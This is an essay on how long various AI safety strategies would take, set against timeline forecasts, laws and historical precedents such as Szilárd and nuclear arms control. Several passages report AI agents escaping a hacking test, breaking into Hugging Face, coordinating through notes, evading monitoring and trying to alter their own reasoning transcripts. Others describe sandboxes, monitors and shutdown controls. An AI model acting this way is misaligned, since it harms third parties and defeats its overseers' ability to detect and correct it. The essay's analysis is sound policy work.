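Surveys have a different weakness because their results depend heavily on how the question is framed. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the full automation of every occupation the same chance only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer. The results also depend on analysts' choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent supplies only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts must choose how to fit a curve to each respondent's answers and how to combine the curves. A survey's headline date could therefore move by years without any change in the respondents' views.

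A deeper problem is that experts may all be ignorant of the same thing. Ord is right that disagreement among experts is a reason to be unsure, but it measures only how far their opinions differ. If nobody knows how hard the remaining problems are, superhuman AI may arrive well before or well after the dates most forecasters expect, and averaging their forecasts won't reveal that.

AI has also progressed faster in mathematics than forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey that Todd describes, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematical problems, which was higher than most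 forecasts. The score had reached 94% by September. The panel that gives 2050 for AGI also underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked it how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. METR measured just over three hours while the survey was still open.

I would be wrong to bring the dates forward in every kind of forecast, even though these errors all run in the same direction.

 

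The same forecasters mostly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Ord's milestone, a change in the whole course of civilisation, is more like those measures than like a mathematics test. The record is therefore a stronger reason to bring forward forecasts of when AI will solve problems with checkable answers than forecasts of when it will transform the world.

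Forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. FutureSearch recounts that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that, as part of the second shift, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Because these estimates are so unstable, a difference of ten percentage points in a strategy's chance of finishing in time means very little, but the gap between 80% for a five-year strategy and 36% for a 25-year one is large enough to base plans on.

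## Safety strategies and how long each takes

A strategy that takes five years is far more likely to be ready in time than one that takes 25, so the time each strategy takes matters. Many are faster than one might expect from the argument for early preparation. The slow ones are slow for different reasons, and whether more money or better AI would help depends on the reason.

### What makes a strategy slow

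Some work consists of steps that people must take one after another. A researcher who needs the result of one experiment to design the next can't run both at once, however many assistants she has. The number of such steps is the work's serial depth. Suppose a research programme would take one team 20 years, and 5 of those years are serial. With *n* equally good teams it takes

5 + 15/*n* years,

so ten teams would need six and a half years, and no number of teams could finish in under five. Faster workers are a different matter. AI that reasons ten times as fast as people would shorten the serial part too, except where the work has to wait for something in the world, such as a clinical trial.

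Physical construction also takes time. A country that wants spare transformers for its power grid, for example, has to manufacture and install them. AI can improve the plans but can't make concrete dry faster, and more money speeds up the work only until there is a shortage of factories or electricians.

Other strategies can't take effect without political consent, whether from legislators and voters or from rival companies and states. Money can pay for drafting and campaigning, but opponents can spend money too. Consent may be out of reach for years and then come within a week of a scare, so the average pace of past legislation is a poor guide to how long the next law will take.

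People learn some things only when something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal test of their hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that the agents had passed notes to one another for months beforehand, and that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. OpenAI announced tighter controls in August. In late September it disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

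One failure led to one round of repairs, which wasn't enough. Testers can provoke some failures early instead of waiting for them to happen. Money and AI both make this easier, but testers can't provoke failures in a system that hasn't been built.

### Alignment and interpretability research

Alignment research would reduce the danger most directly. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing by studying its internal activity, so that developers could find a dangerous goal before the system acts on it. If both kinds of research succeeded, most of the other strategies would matter much less.

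Nobody has a good estimate of how long this will take, but the history gives a rough lower bound. Good described the problem in 1959, and the field in its present form dates from about 2015. Eleven years later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of the most advanced training runs. Ideally these would be safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. But OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

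If OpenAI is right about that, the research has great serial depth, meaning that many steps must happen one after another. Researchers train a model, find how it fails, explain the failure and devise a remedy. They can't find out whether the remedy still works on the next model until that model exists. If each round takes six months and the problem needs twenty rounds, the work takes ten years. AI assistance could shorten each round, but the main uncertainty is the number of rounds, which may be three or a hundred.

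The eleven years since 2015 are weak evidence of what the next eleven could achieve. For most of that time the field was tiny and had no capable systems to experiment on, so progress could be much faster from now on. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) happens to allow eleven years too. In the scenario it recommends, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and humanity delays superhuman AI until 2040, while companies scale up slowly and publish all their AI research. Those dates reflect the judgement of people who have thought hard about the problem, but they are definite partly because a scenario needs dates.

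Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, is less willing to set a date. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he recalls spending several years trying to speed up AI before recognising that alignment "didn't come free". He and his co-author Nate Soares present the choice there as one between rushing ahead and taking as long as it takes to do the job properly.

For now, companies rely heavily on catching bad behavior. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes on OpenAI's behalf that the company monitors everything its newest models do, including the reasoning they write out before they act, and that a model must pass an alignment test before wider use inside the company. Critics on the expert panel whose grades for the companies appear below object that "detection is not prevention".

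Detection also has problems. Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI told reporters that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to alter the transcripts of their own reasoning. His colleague Alan Chan described the AI tools that investigators used to review the records as "super, super unreliable", Gioino writes. AI assistance can shorten research, and so the lead time, only as far as researchers can trust it.

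### Training researchers

Safety research needs people to do it and people outside the AI companies who can check it. Building a field of such researchers shortens the parts of other strategies that can be done in parallel. How long it takes to build the field depends on how long it takes to train people who can train others.

A doctorate takes about five years. If a field has 100 supervisors, each with three students at a time, and a third of the graduates go on to supervise, it will have 200 supervisors after five years and 400 after ten. Doubling the scholarships today wouldn't increase the number of supervisors until the early 2030s. The field can also grow by recruiting experienced machine-learning engineers or security specialists, who can probably become useful within a year or so. Funding is effective for this kind of recruitment.

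Money can also move people between employers without adding anyone to the field. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI hired the head of its Preparedness team from Anthropic. A funder who wants more researchers rather than higher salaries would do better to support training or hire from outside AI safety.

Carrying out the new laws will soon take people too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Illinois will require independent audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and that the White House has told such developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December this year. Companies can sign contracts by then, but there may not be enough auditors who understand these systems and don't depend on the companies for their careers. AI may take over much of the routine checking, but using a company's own model to audit that company would create a new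 problem, because the auditor would be relying on the company's product.

Field-building therefore takes a year or two when it recruits people with neighbouring skills, and about a decade when the field trains a new generation itself. The decade is the better argument for starting early, because training is still worth attempting on that timescale but would take too long if it began only after a warning.

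### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published statement of which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development, and Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise to "halt further development" until it has specified them. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends what to do, top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

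Companies can write or change such a document in weeks, without anyone else's consent. OpenAI's actions in the second half of 2026 show how fast this can happen. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence at completing tasks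 against unauthorised behavior, and its head of safety said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

By 18 November OpenAI had given a fuller account of its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes layers of protection for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). When staff use a model internally, the company tests its alignment and watches its behavior closely, and after release it also guards against misuse by customers. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives some specifics. Training runs without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the network. For research jobs, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, which is quick for a company but long enough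 for a program to do a lot.

The November account came four months after the July disclosure. That is an excellent lead time, but the response began only after a break-in at another company. If the failure had been irreversible, a four-month response would have been useless.

Critics doubt that the people who apply the framework still have enough authority. In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), adding that strong leaders for each type of risk now reported to the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks.

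There is a reasonable case for having risk specialists work beside the engineers, since they may notice more than a central office would. The worry is that nobody would have an overview of the risks or be accountable for the decision to stop. The Next Web proposed judging OpenAI by whether it announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. September's results were mixed, since OpenAI itself disclosed the pause in training, but the Wall Street Journal was first to report the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra.

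A change more important for lead times came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its framework's commitment to pause unilaterally (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned such pledges, and that some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers call this a "moving goalpost" that has undermined safety frameworks in general.

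Companies have some reason to make their safety pledges conditional on what rivals do. If the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, a less careful one may build the same dangerous system a few months later. OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed to keep cautious companies from being left behind, and says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But a company could carry out the old, unconditional pledge alone, on the day it found a danger. It can act on the new, conditional pledge only once rivals agree, possibly including rivals in China, so the new pledge takes as long to put into effect as an international agreement.

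The *AI Safety Index*, published in July, is the latest independent grading of the companies. Seven experts, including Russell, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lower for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping much more capable AI under control. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies got an F.

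These grades are opinions, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. However, it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the reviewers could not consider the break-in or the response. They also credited OpenAI with strong outside testing and Anthropic with leading the industry in transparency, which makes the low marks for existential safety harder to attribute to hostility.

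OpenAI's newest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), would extend the idea of thresholds to superhuman AI itself. In it, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman call on companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to loosen each limit only after somebody has shown that there are enough safeguards. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. The proposal omits the parts that take a long time to negotiate. Constantin points out that they don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

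### Law and inspection bodies

Four AI companies have just withdrawn safety promises, which they couldn't have done if the promises had been written into law. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the July grades as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have put anything durable in its place. Some replacements are on the way, mostly from American states.

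California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours for a report. It applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), which describes both laws, gives the maximum fine for a first violation as $1 million, equal to about thirteen minutes of revenue for a company like OpenAI, whose revenue is running at more than $40 billion a year.

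Illinois has gone furthest, with a law, SB 315, that the governor signed in July 2026 and that takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). So even after political agreement, the first audits are about a year and a half away.

These are short lead times, and the laws already affect what companies do. In May, OpenAI (2026) published an explanation of how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act has required the main developers to have a safety framework since August 2025. But the duties are modest. A 72-hour deadline helps only after a company has noticed an incident, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been coordinating for months before anyone caught them.

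Governments can act much faster when they already have the power to do so. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model called Fable 5, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended under export-control rules, citing national security. In the same period OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). A legislature can therefore remove most of the delay from future decisions by passing a general power early and leaving the details for later. But officials may use such a power badly or for another purpose.

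A permanent federal inspection body is further off. On 4 December Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills in Congress, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to evaluate advanced AI and block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before any advanced model's release. None has passed. After one does, the regulator will still have to hire staff and write its tests, so two to five years from today seems a fair guess for a working body.

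Nearly all of this delay is political, and political agreement has come quickly since the summer's incidents. At its first meeting, in October, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks and assigned an official to set up incident reporting. Within seven weeks it had set the December deadline for hiring auditors. OpenAI now supports bills it had not endorsed before, which Lehane attributes to the recent jump in capabilities.

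Money has also been spent to discourage AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that started with more than $100 million for this purpose. One of its backers was Brockman, who also co-wrote the proposal for limits that appeared on OpenAI's website this month. The fund reported no new donations in the last quarter before the midterm elections, and groups that favour AI safety had become major donors.

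AI can help lawyers draft a bill, but it can do little about legislators who oppose it. International agreements with verification face political opposition too, on a larger scale.

### Society's resilience

All the strategies described so far try to change what AI systems can do or who gets them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that this becomes harder as AI gets cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. If that number grows into the thousands, a government will not be able to monitor them all.

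Bernardi and colleagues propose to accept that a dangerous ability will spread and to reduce the harm it does. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt, for example by hiding its employees' contact details, which the paper calls avoidance. It can also make an attempt less likely to succeed by training staff to recognise such emails and requiring several people to approve access to sensitive files, which is defence. False documents on the company's servers can make a successful theft less useful, which is remedy. The paper applies the same scheme to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers and to election manipulation, where the remedy in an extreme case might be to hold the vote again.

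Defences against an AI-enabled attack have to be ready by the time attackers can carry it out, which may be long before superhuman AI exists. If prices keep falling as they did for GPT-3, a model that only the richest companies can train today will cost a tenth as much to train in two years. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may give the people protecting computer systems an advantage.

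Lead times range from weeks to years. Staff training takes weeks. AI has already made it faster to find software flaws and draft repairs, and money would speed up both further. Installing the repairs is slower, especially on old machines that have to keep running. OpenAI lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among problems that have "persisted for decades". The slowest work is replacing or duplicating systems on a large scale. The American plan to replace vulnerable cryptography covers 19 years, and duplicating the vital parts of a power grid or water system would take years of construction.

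Societies also adapted slowly in the past. In Britain, the numbers of smokers and of pedestrians hit by cars rose and fell over decades, and Bernardi and colleagues attribute part of the fall in pedestrian deaths to deliberate measures such as speed limits. But societies can start building resilience to AI before it causes harm, and much of that work is worth doing anyway. Good backups, for example, make a hospital safer from ordinary criminals even if superhuman AI never comes.

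Backups and approval rules are designed for attackers of roughly known ability. They would give defenders time against a moderately capable system that had escaped control, but perhaps very little against a superhuman one that outperformed whole organisations of experts.

### Making people more intelligent

Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that people as they are now are unlikely to solve alignment in time. They propose halting the development of superhuman AI and using the pause to produce people intelligent enough to solve it. They would still regard it as a tragedy if humanity never created superhuman AI.

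One way to do this would be to select or edit the genes of embryos, but the children would have to grow up before they could help, and that can't be sped up. In the scenario by Larsen and colleagues, superhuman AI arrives in 2040 even with a treaty to delay it. A child conceived in January 2027 would be twelve that year and might finish a doctorate in 2054. Some companies already rank embryos by genetic scores that weakly predict intelligence, but a large effect would need techniques that don't yet work in people. If those took eight years to develop, the lead time would be about 36 years. Extending Ord's forecast in the same way as before gives such a strategy about a 30% chance of being ready in time, and Kokotajlo's gives it less than 10%.

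Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Researchers might deliver many genetic changes to the cells of a living brain, or connect the brain to a computer. Either would need trials, and checking for harm ten years after treatment takes at least ten years. AI could help choose which genes to change, and money could pay for several approaches in parallel, but neither would shorten that follow-up period. Nobody has shown that any treatment makes a healthy adult a much better researcher.

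Enhancement is also politically difficult, since many countries forbid heritable changes to human embryos. The plan depends on the halt, because more intelligent people could build superhuman AI faster as well as align it. Without a halt, enhancement is probably too slow to matter. A halt of several decades would make it one of the more promising strategies, because it would have time to work and alignment would still need solving.

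### Lead times compared

The table's lead times are counted from December 2026. They are rough judgements from the evidence above, and the true figure for alignment research could fall well outside its range. They also treat each strategy separately, although some have to wait for others. Illinois can require an audit in 2028, but the auditors can look only for dangers that researchers have by then learned to detect. A legal system may therefore be in place for years before audits can detect the most important dangers.

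| Strategy | Main cause of delay | Likely lead time | State in December 2026 | Years or decades? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | Serial steps, and failures that appear only in newer models | Unknown; perhaps 10 years or more | Companies monitor models but can't yet make rigorous safety cases | Possibly decades |
| Training researchers | Serial steps: each generation has to train the next | 1–2 years for recruits from related fields; about 10 for a new generation | Demand for auditors is rising quickly | Years |
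| Company frameworks | Learning from failures | Weeks to months | Widespread among the leading companies; best overall grade C+ | Less than a year |
| Pauses that depend on rivals | Political consent | Unknown | Companies endorse the idea but have agreed no terms | Years, if rivals agree at all |
| State laws | Political consent | 1–2 years after signature | California's in force; New York's and Illinois's start in January 2027; Illinois audits from 2028 | Years |
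| Federal inspection body | Political consent, then hiring | 2–5 years | Three bills in Congress | Years |
| Resilience: training and software repairs | Maintenance and installation | Months to a few years | AI finds flaws faster than owners fix them | Years |
| Resilience: infrastructure and cryptography | Physical construction and replacement | 10–20 years | Replacement of cryptography under way, with federal deadlines from 2030 to 2035 | Decades for the slowest parts |
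| Enhancing adults | Serial steps in clinical trials | 10–20 years or more | No proven treatment | Probably decades |
| Enhancing embryos | Human growth | 30–40 years | Weak selection only | Decades |

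## What past attempts to prepare decades ahead achieved

Anyone who starts a 20-year safety strategy today will have to do much of the work before seeing the machine it is meant for. The results of past attempts to prepare for dangers that did not yet exist give some idea of what such work can achieve.

### A search for precedents

In 2020 AI Impacts looked for past efforts that resembled early work on AI safety. One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about half an hour on each of 20 candidates and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. The number of years between the action and the expected danger had the most weight, 20 points out of 44. Lack of feedback had 10, because people who can't learn from their mistakes have to get the solution right the first time. The remaining points covered the novelty and severity of the threat, whether other scientists shared the concern, how complex a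 prediction the solution needed, and whether the solution was useful for anything else.

For comparison, AI Impacts included the physicist Leó Szilárd's actions on nuclear weapons, which it scored at 7.24. No candidate was clearly as prescient, and the average score was 5.6. The American response to a supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union scored lowest, at 3.22, because people were reacting to a danger they thought they already faced.

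AI Impacts counts six cases as promising for further study, although it describes only five. Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. Diplomats negotiated a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Open Quantum Safe project develops post-quantum cryptography, and a 2006 conference on the subject may be the sixth case. Engineers prepare power grids for severe solar storms, which come decades or centuries apart. A spreading fungus threatens the Cavendish banana, and growers and scientists are looking for a successor.

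Fleming's warning scored highest of these, at 7.11, but probably deserves less. AI Impacts says it came more than 20 years before the first penicillin-resistant bacteria, but researchers had already reported resistant staphylococci in 1942. Errors like this are hard to avoid in half an hour, and Korzekwa's high estimates were on average 80% above the low ones, so the exact ranking means little.

The scores for lack of feedback are more useful. They averaged only 3.8, and no case scored above 7. Even the Swiss, who built mountain defences for an invasion that never came, could watch other countries' wars to see which weapons and tactics worked. AI Impacts suggests that either feedback is common and people preparing for AI will get some too, or AI is a rare exception. Both seem partly right, since OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face break-in but nobody can yet learn from a superhuman system's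 failures.

### Szilárd's patent

Szilárd fled Germany for London in 1933. He had read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which imagined atomic bombs. In a draft memoir, *England 1933*, he recalls walking through London that autumn and thinking about Ernest Rutherford's remark that anyone who expected to release atomic energy on a large scale was "talking moonshine". Rutherford was the leading nuclear physicist of the time. It occurred to Szilárd that some element might give off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. Each reaction could then set off two more, and about 80 doublings would be enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

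Szilárd applied for a patent on the idea in 1934. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein concludes that the text describes no workable bomb or reactor. Szilárd could not name an element that behaved in the required way because nobody knew of one, and much of the scheme relied on hypothetical particles made of several neutrons. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable for other physicists to dismiss him.

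The purpose of Szilárd's patent is disputed. He asked the British government to keep it secret, and the Admiralty accepted it in 1936 after the War Office had refused, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*. Katja Grace studied Szilárd for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on AI alignment. MIRI's *New report* gives her conclusions that it is unclear whether he wanted to hide the technology or to interest the military in it, and that the patent did neither. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein favours the second explanation. On his account, a secret military patent would force security officials and technical experts to examine the idea, and Szilárd hoped they would fund research. They didn't. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he was later glad, because he thought an early search in Britain might have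 led to Germany getting the bomb first.

Szilárd understood the politics of early warning better than the physics. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* quotes his prediction that many people would think action premature "until it will be too late to take any action".

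By the end of 1938, Szilárd had given up. According to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December asking it to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same month, the chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms split when they absorb neutrons (fission). Szilárd heard about the discovery in January and cancelled his request.

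Szilárd's five-year lead on the idea of a chain reaction gave him very little advantage once news of fission spread. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week of the news. But Szilárd had also spent those years thinking about what physicists should do if a chain reaction turned out to be possible, which hardly anyone else had done.

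### The campaign for secrecy

Szilárd asked Fermi to keep quiet about chain reactions. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He put the chance that fission would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction at about 10%, which he called remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilárd thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions. People now disagree about AI in much the same way.

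In March 1939 the Columbia physicists found that fission releases neutrons. They sent their results to a journal but asked it to delay printing them. Szilárd's circle then tried to extend the arrangement abroad. Under their plan, journals would record the date of each paper so that nobody lost credit, and laboratories in friendly countries would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr, though he had doubts.

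Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to keep its results secret. Weart gives several reasons. The French believed in open science and needed discoveries to attract money. They expected a bomb to take many years, if anyone could build one at all. They had also heard about the secrecy plan only from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and Fermi had written to them two days after Szilárd without mentioning it. On 22 April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. The estimate prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

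A year later, keeping results secret worked. In spring 1940 Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it was suitable for a reactor. Szilárd asked him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of the department sided with Szilárd, and the result went unpublished. German scientists later measured carbon too, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Szilárd also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. By that summer physicists were screening all American papers on fission, without the government's involvement, through a committee under Gregory Breit, who had learned of the problem from Szilárd and a friend.

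The scientists changed their minds because German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, one of the most influential American physicists, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Szilárd had argued for years without winning their consent, but his efforts had produced a workable procedure that scientists could adopt within weeks once they agreed.

Grace concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways events could have gone. This may not have made much difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

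His best-known act probably mattered even less. In August 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Roosevelt believed the warning and set up a committee, but it did little for two years. Wellerstein attributes the Manhattan Project instead to a 1941 British report and to the science administrator Vannevar Bush, who took control of the research from the committee. Ord calculates that the United States spent over a hundred times as much in the last three years of the programme as in the previous three.

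### Forecasts that were right about the wrong thing

In a separate project, MIRI asked Jonah Sinick to examine how well people plan decades ahead. Sinick doesn't count Szilárd's patent as impressive foresight, arguing that any concentrated energy source can obviously be used as a weapon and that the Nazis were already in power. That seems a little harsh, since most physicists at the time doubted that the energy could be released at all. But Szilárd was reacting to an existing enemy, and his 11 years of warning were fewer than some AI strategies need.

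Sinick's other cases suggest that a forecaster can understand the mechanism and still be wrong about what to do. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out over a century ago how carbon dioxide warms the Earth, and scientists still use his equation. But he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected the warming to do good, so a government that acted on his advice might have burned coal faster.

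Norbert Wiener's warning about machines with the wrong goal now looks far-sighted, but he also predicted that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression. This had not happened nearly fifty years after his death. Sinick thinks Wiener relied too heavily on one big idea and changed his mind too little as evidence came in. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resources, did better than its reputation suggests. Sinick, who had expected failed prophecies, found a conditional claim that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially.

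MIRI published these findings after studying only a few cases and drew no confident conclusions from them. But they suggest that people preparing for AI should trust forecasts of what could go wrong more than forecasts of when it will happen or which policies will help.

### Arms control after the bomb

Planning for the control of nuclear weapons began shortly before the weapons existed. In 1944, Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and negotiate. That September, Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Governments took up the idea of controlling the weapons only after Hiroshima.

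The boldest American plan, of March 1946, would have given a United Nations authority ownership of the world's uranium mines and control of every dangerous nuclear activity. In June, Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's representative, presented a harsher version. It removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and required a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave up anything. The Soviet Union proposed instead to destroy all atomic bombs within three months. Ten countries voted for Baruch's plan in December, but it failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

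Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, argue that this failure had more than one sufficient cause. Stalin was committed to building a bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets that Stalin considered vital. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. If they are right, starting the diplomacy five years sooner would probably have failed too. Early technical work could at most have eased the inspection problem by finding ways to check for bombs that exposed fewer other secrets.

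An arms race followed the failure of Baruch's plan. The two superpowers had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The UN commission that had debated the plan closed in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes from this that partial, targeted controls may be far more feasible than a single world monopoly.

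The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main partial control on nuclear weapons, came into force almost 25 years after the first bomb. The UN first formally discussed the spread of nuclear weapons in 1959, according to To Vima. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in June 1968, and it took effect on 5 March 1970 (IAEA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*), 11 years after that first discussion. By then five states had nuclear weapons, which the treaty allowed them to keep.

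The world came close to nuclear disaster several times between 1960 and 1962. In October 1960 an American radar station in Greenland reported a missile attack after detecting the rising moon. Three months later a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American ships above, and another officer talked him out of it.

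Nuclear arms control is therefore a counterexample to the premise that nobody can complete a safety strategy after the dangerous technology arrives, but not a reassuring one, because surviving the wait took luck. The Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 parties but is under strain. Its review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock, as those of 2015 and 2022 had (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*).

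### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Writers on AI policy often draw lessons from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so and lists the differences they acknowledge between AI and nuclear technology. Companies develop AI, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect. AI also changes faster, and no event like Hiroshima has made governments agree about the danger. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, while there is no obvious point at which further progress in AI stops being useful.

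These differences mostly make controlling AI look harder, and the timing may be worse too. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Both sides took years to build the arsenals that created this vulnerability, and a fast transition to superhuman AI might not leave that much time.

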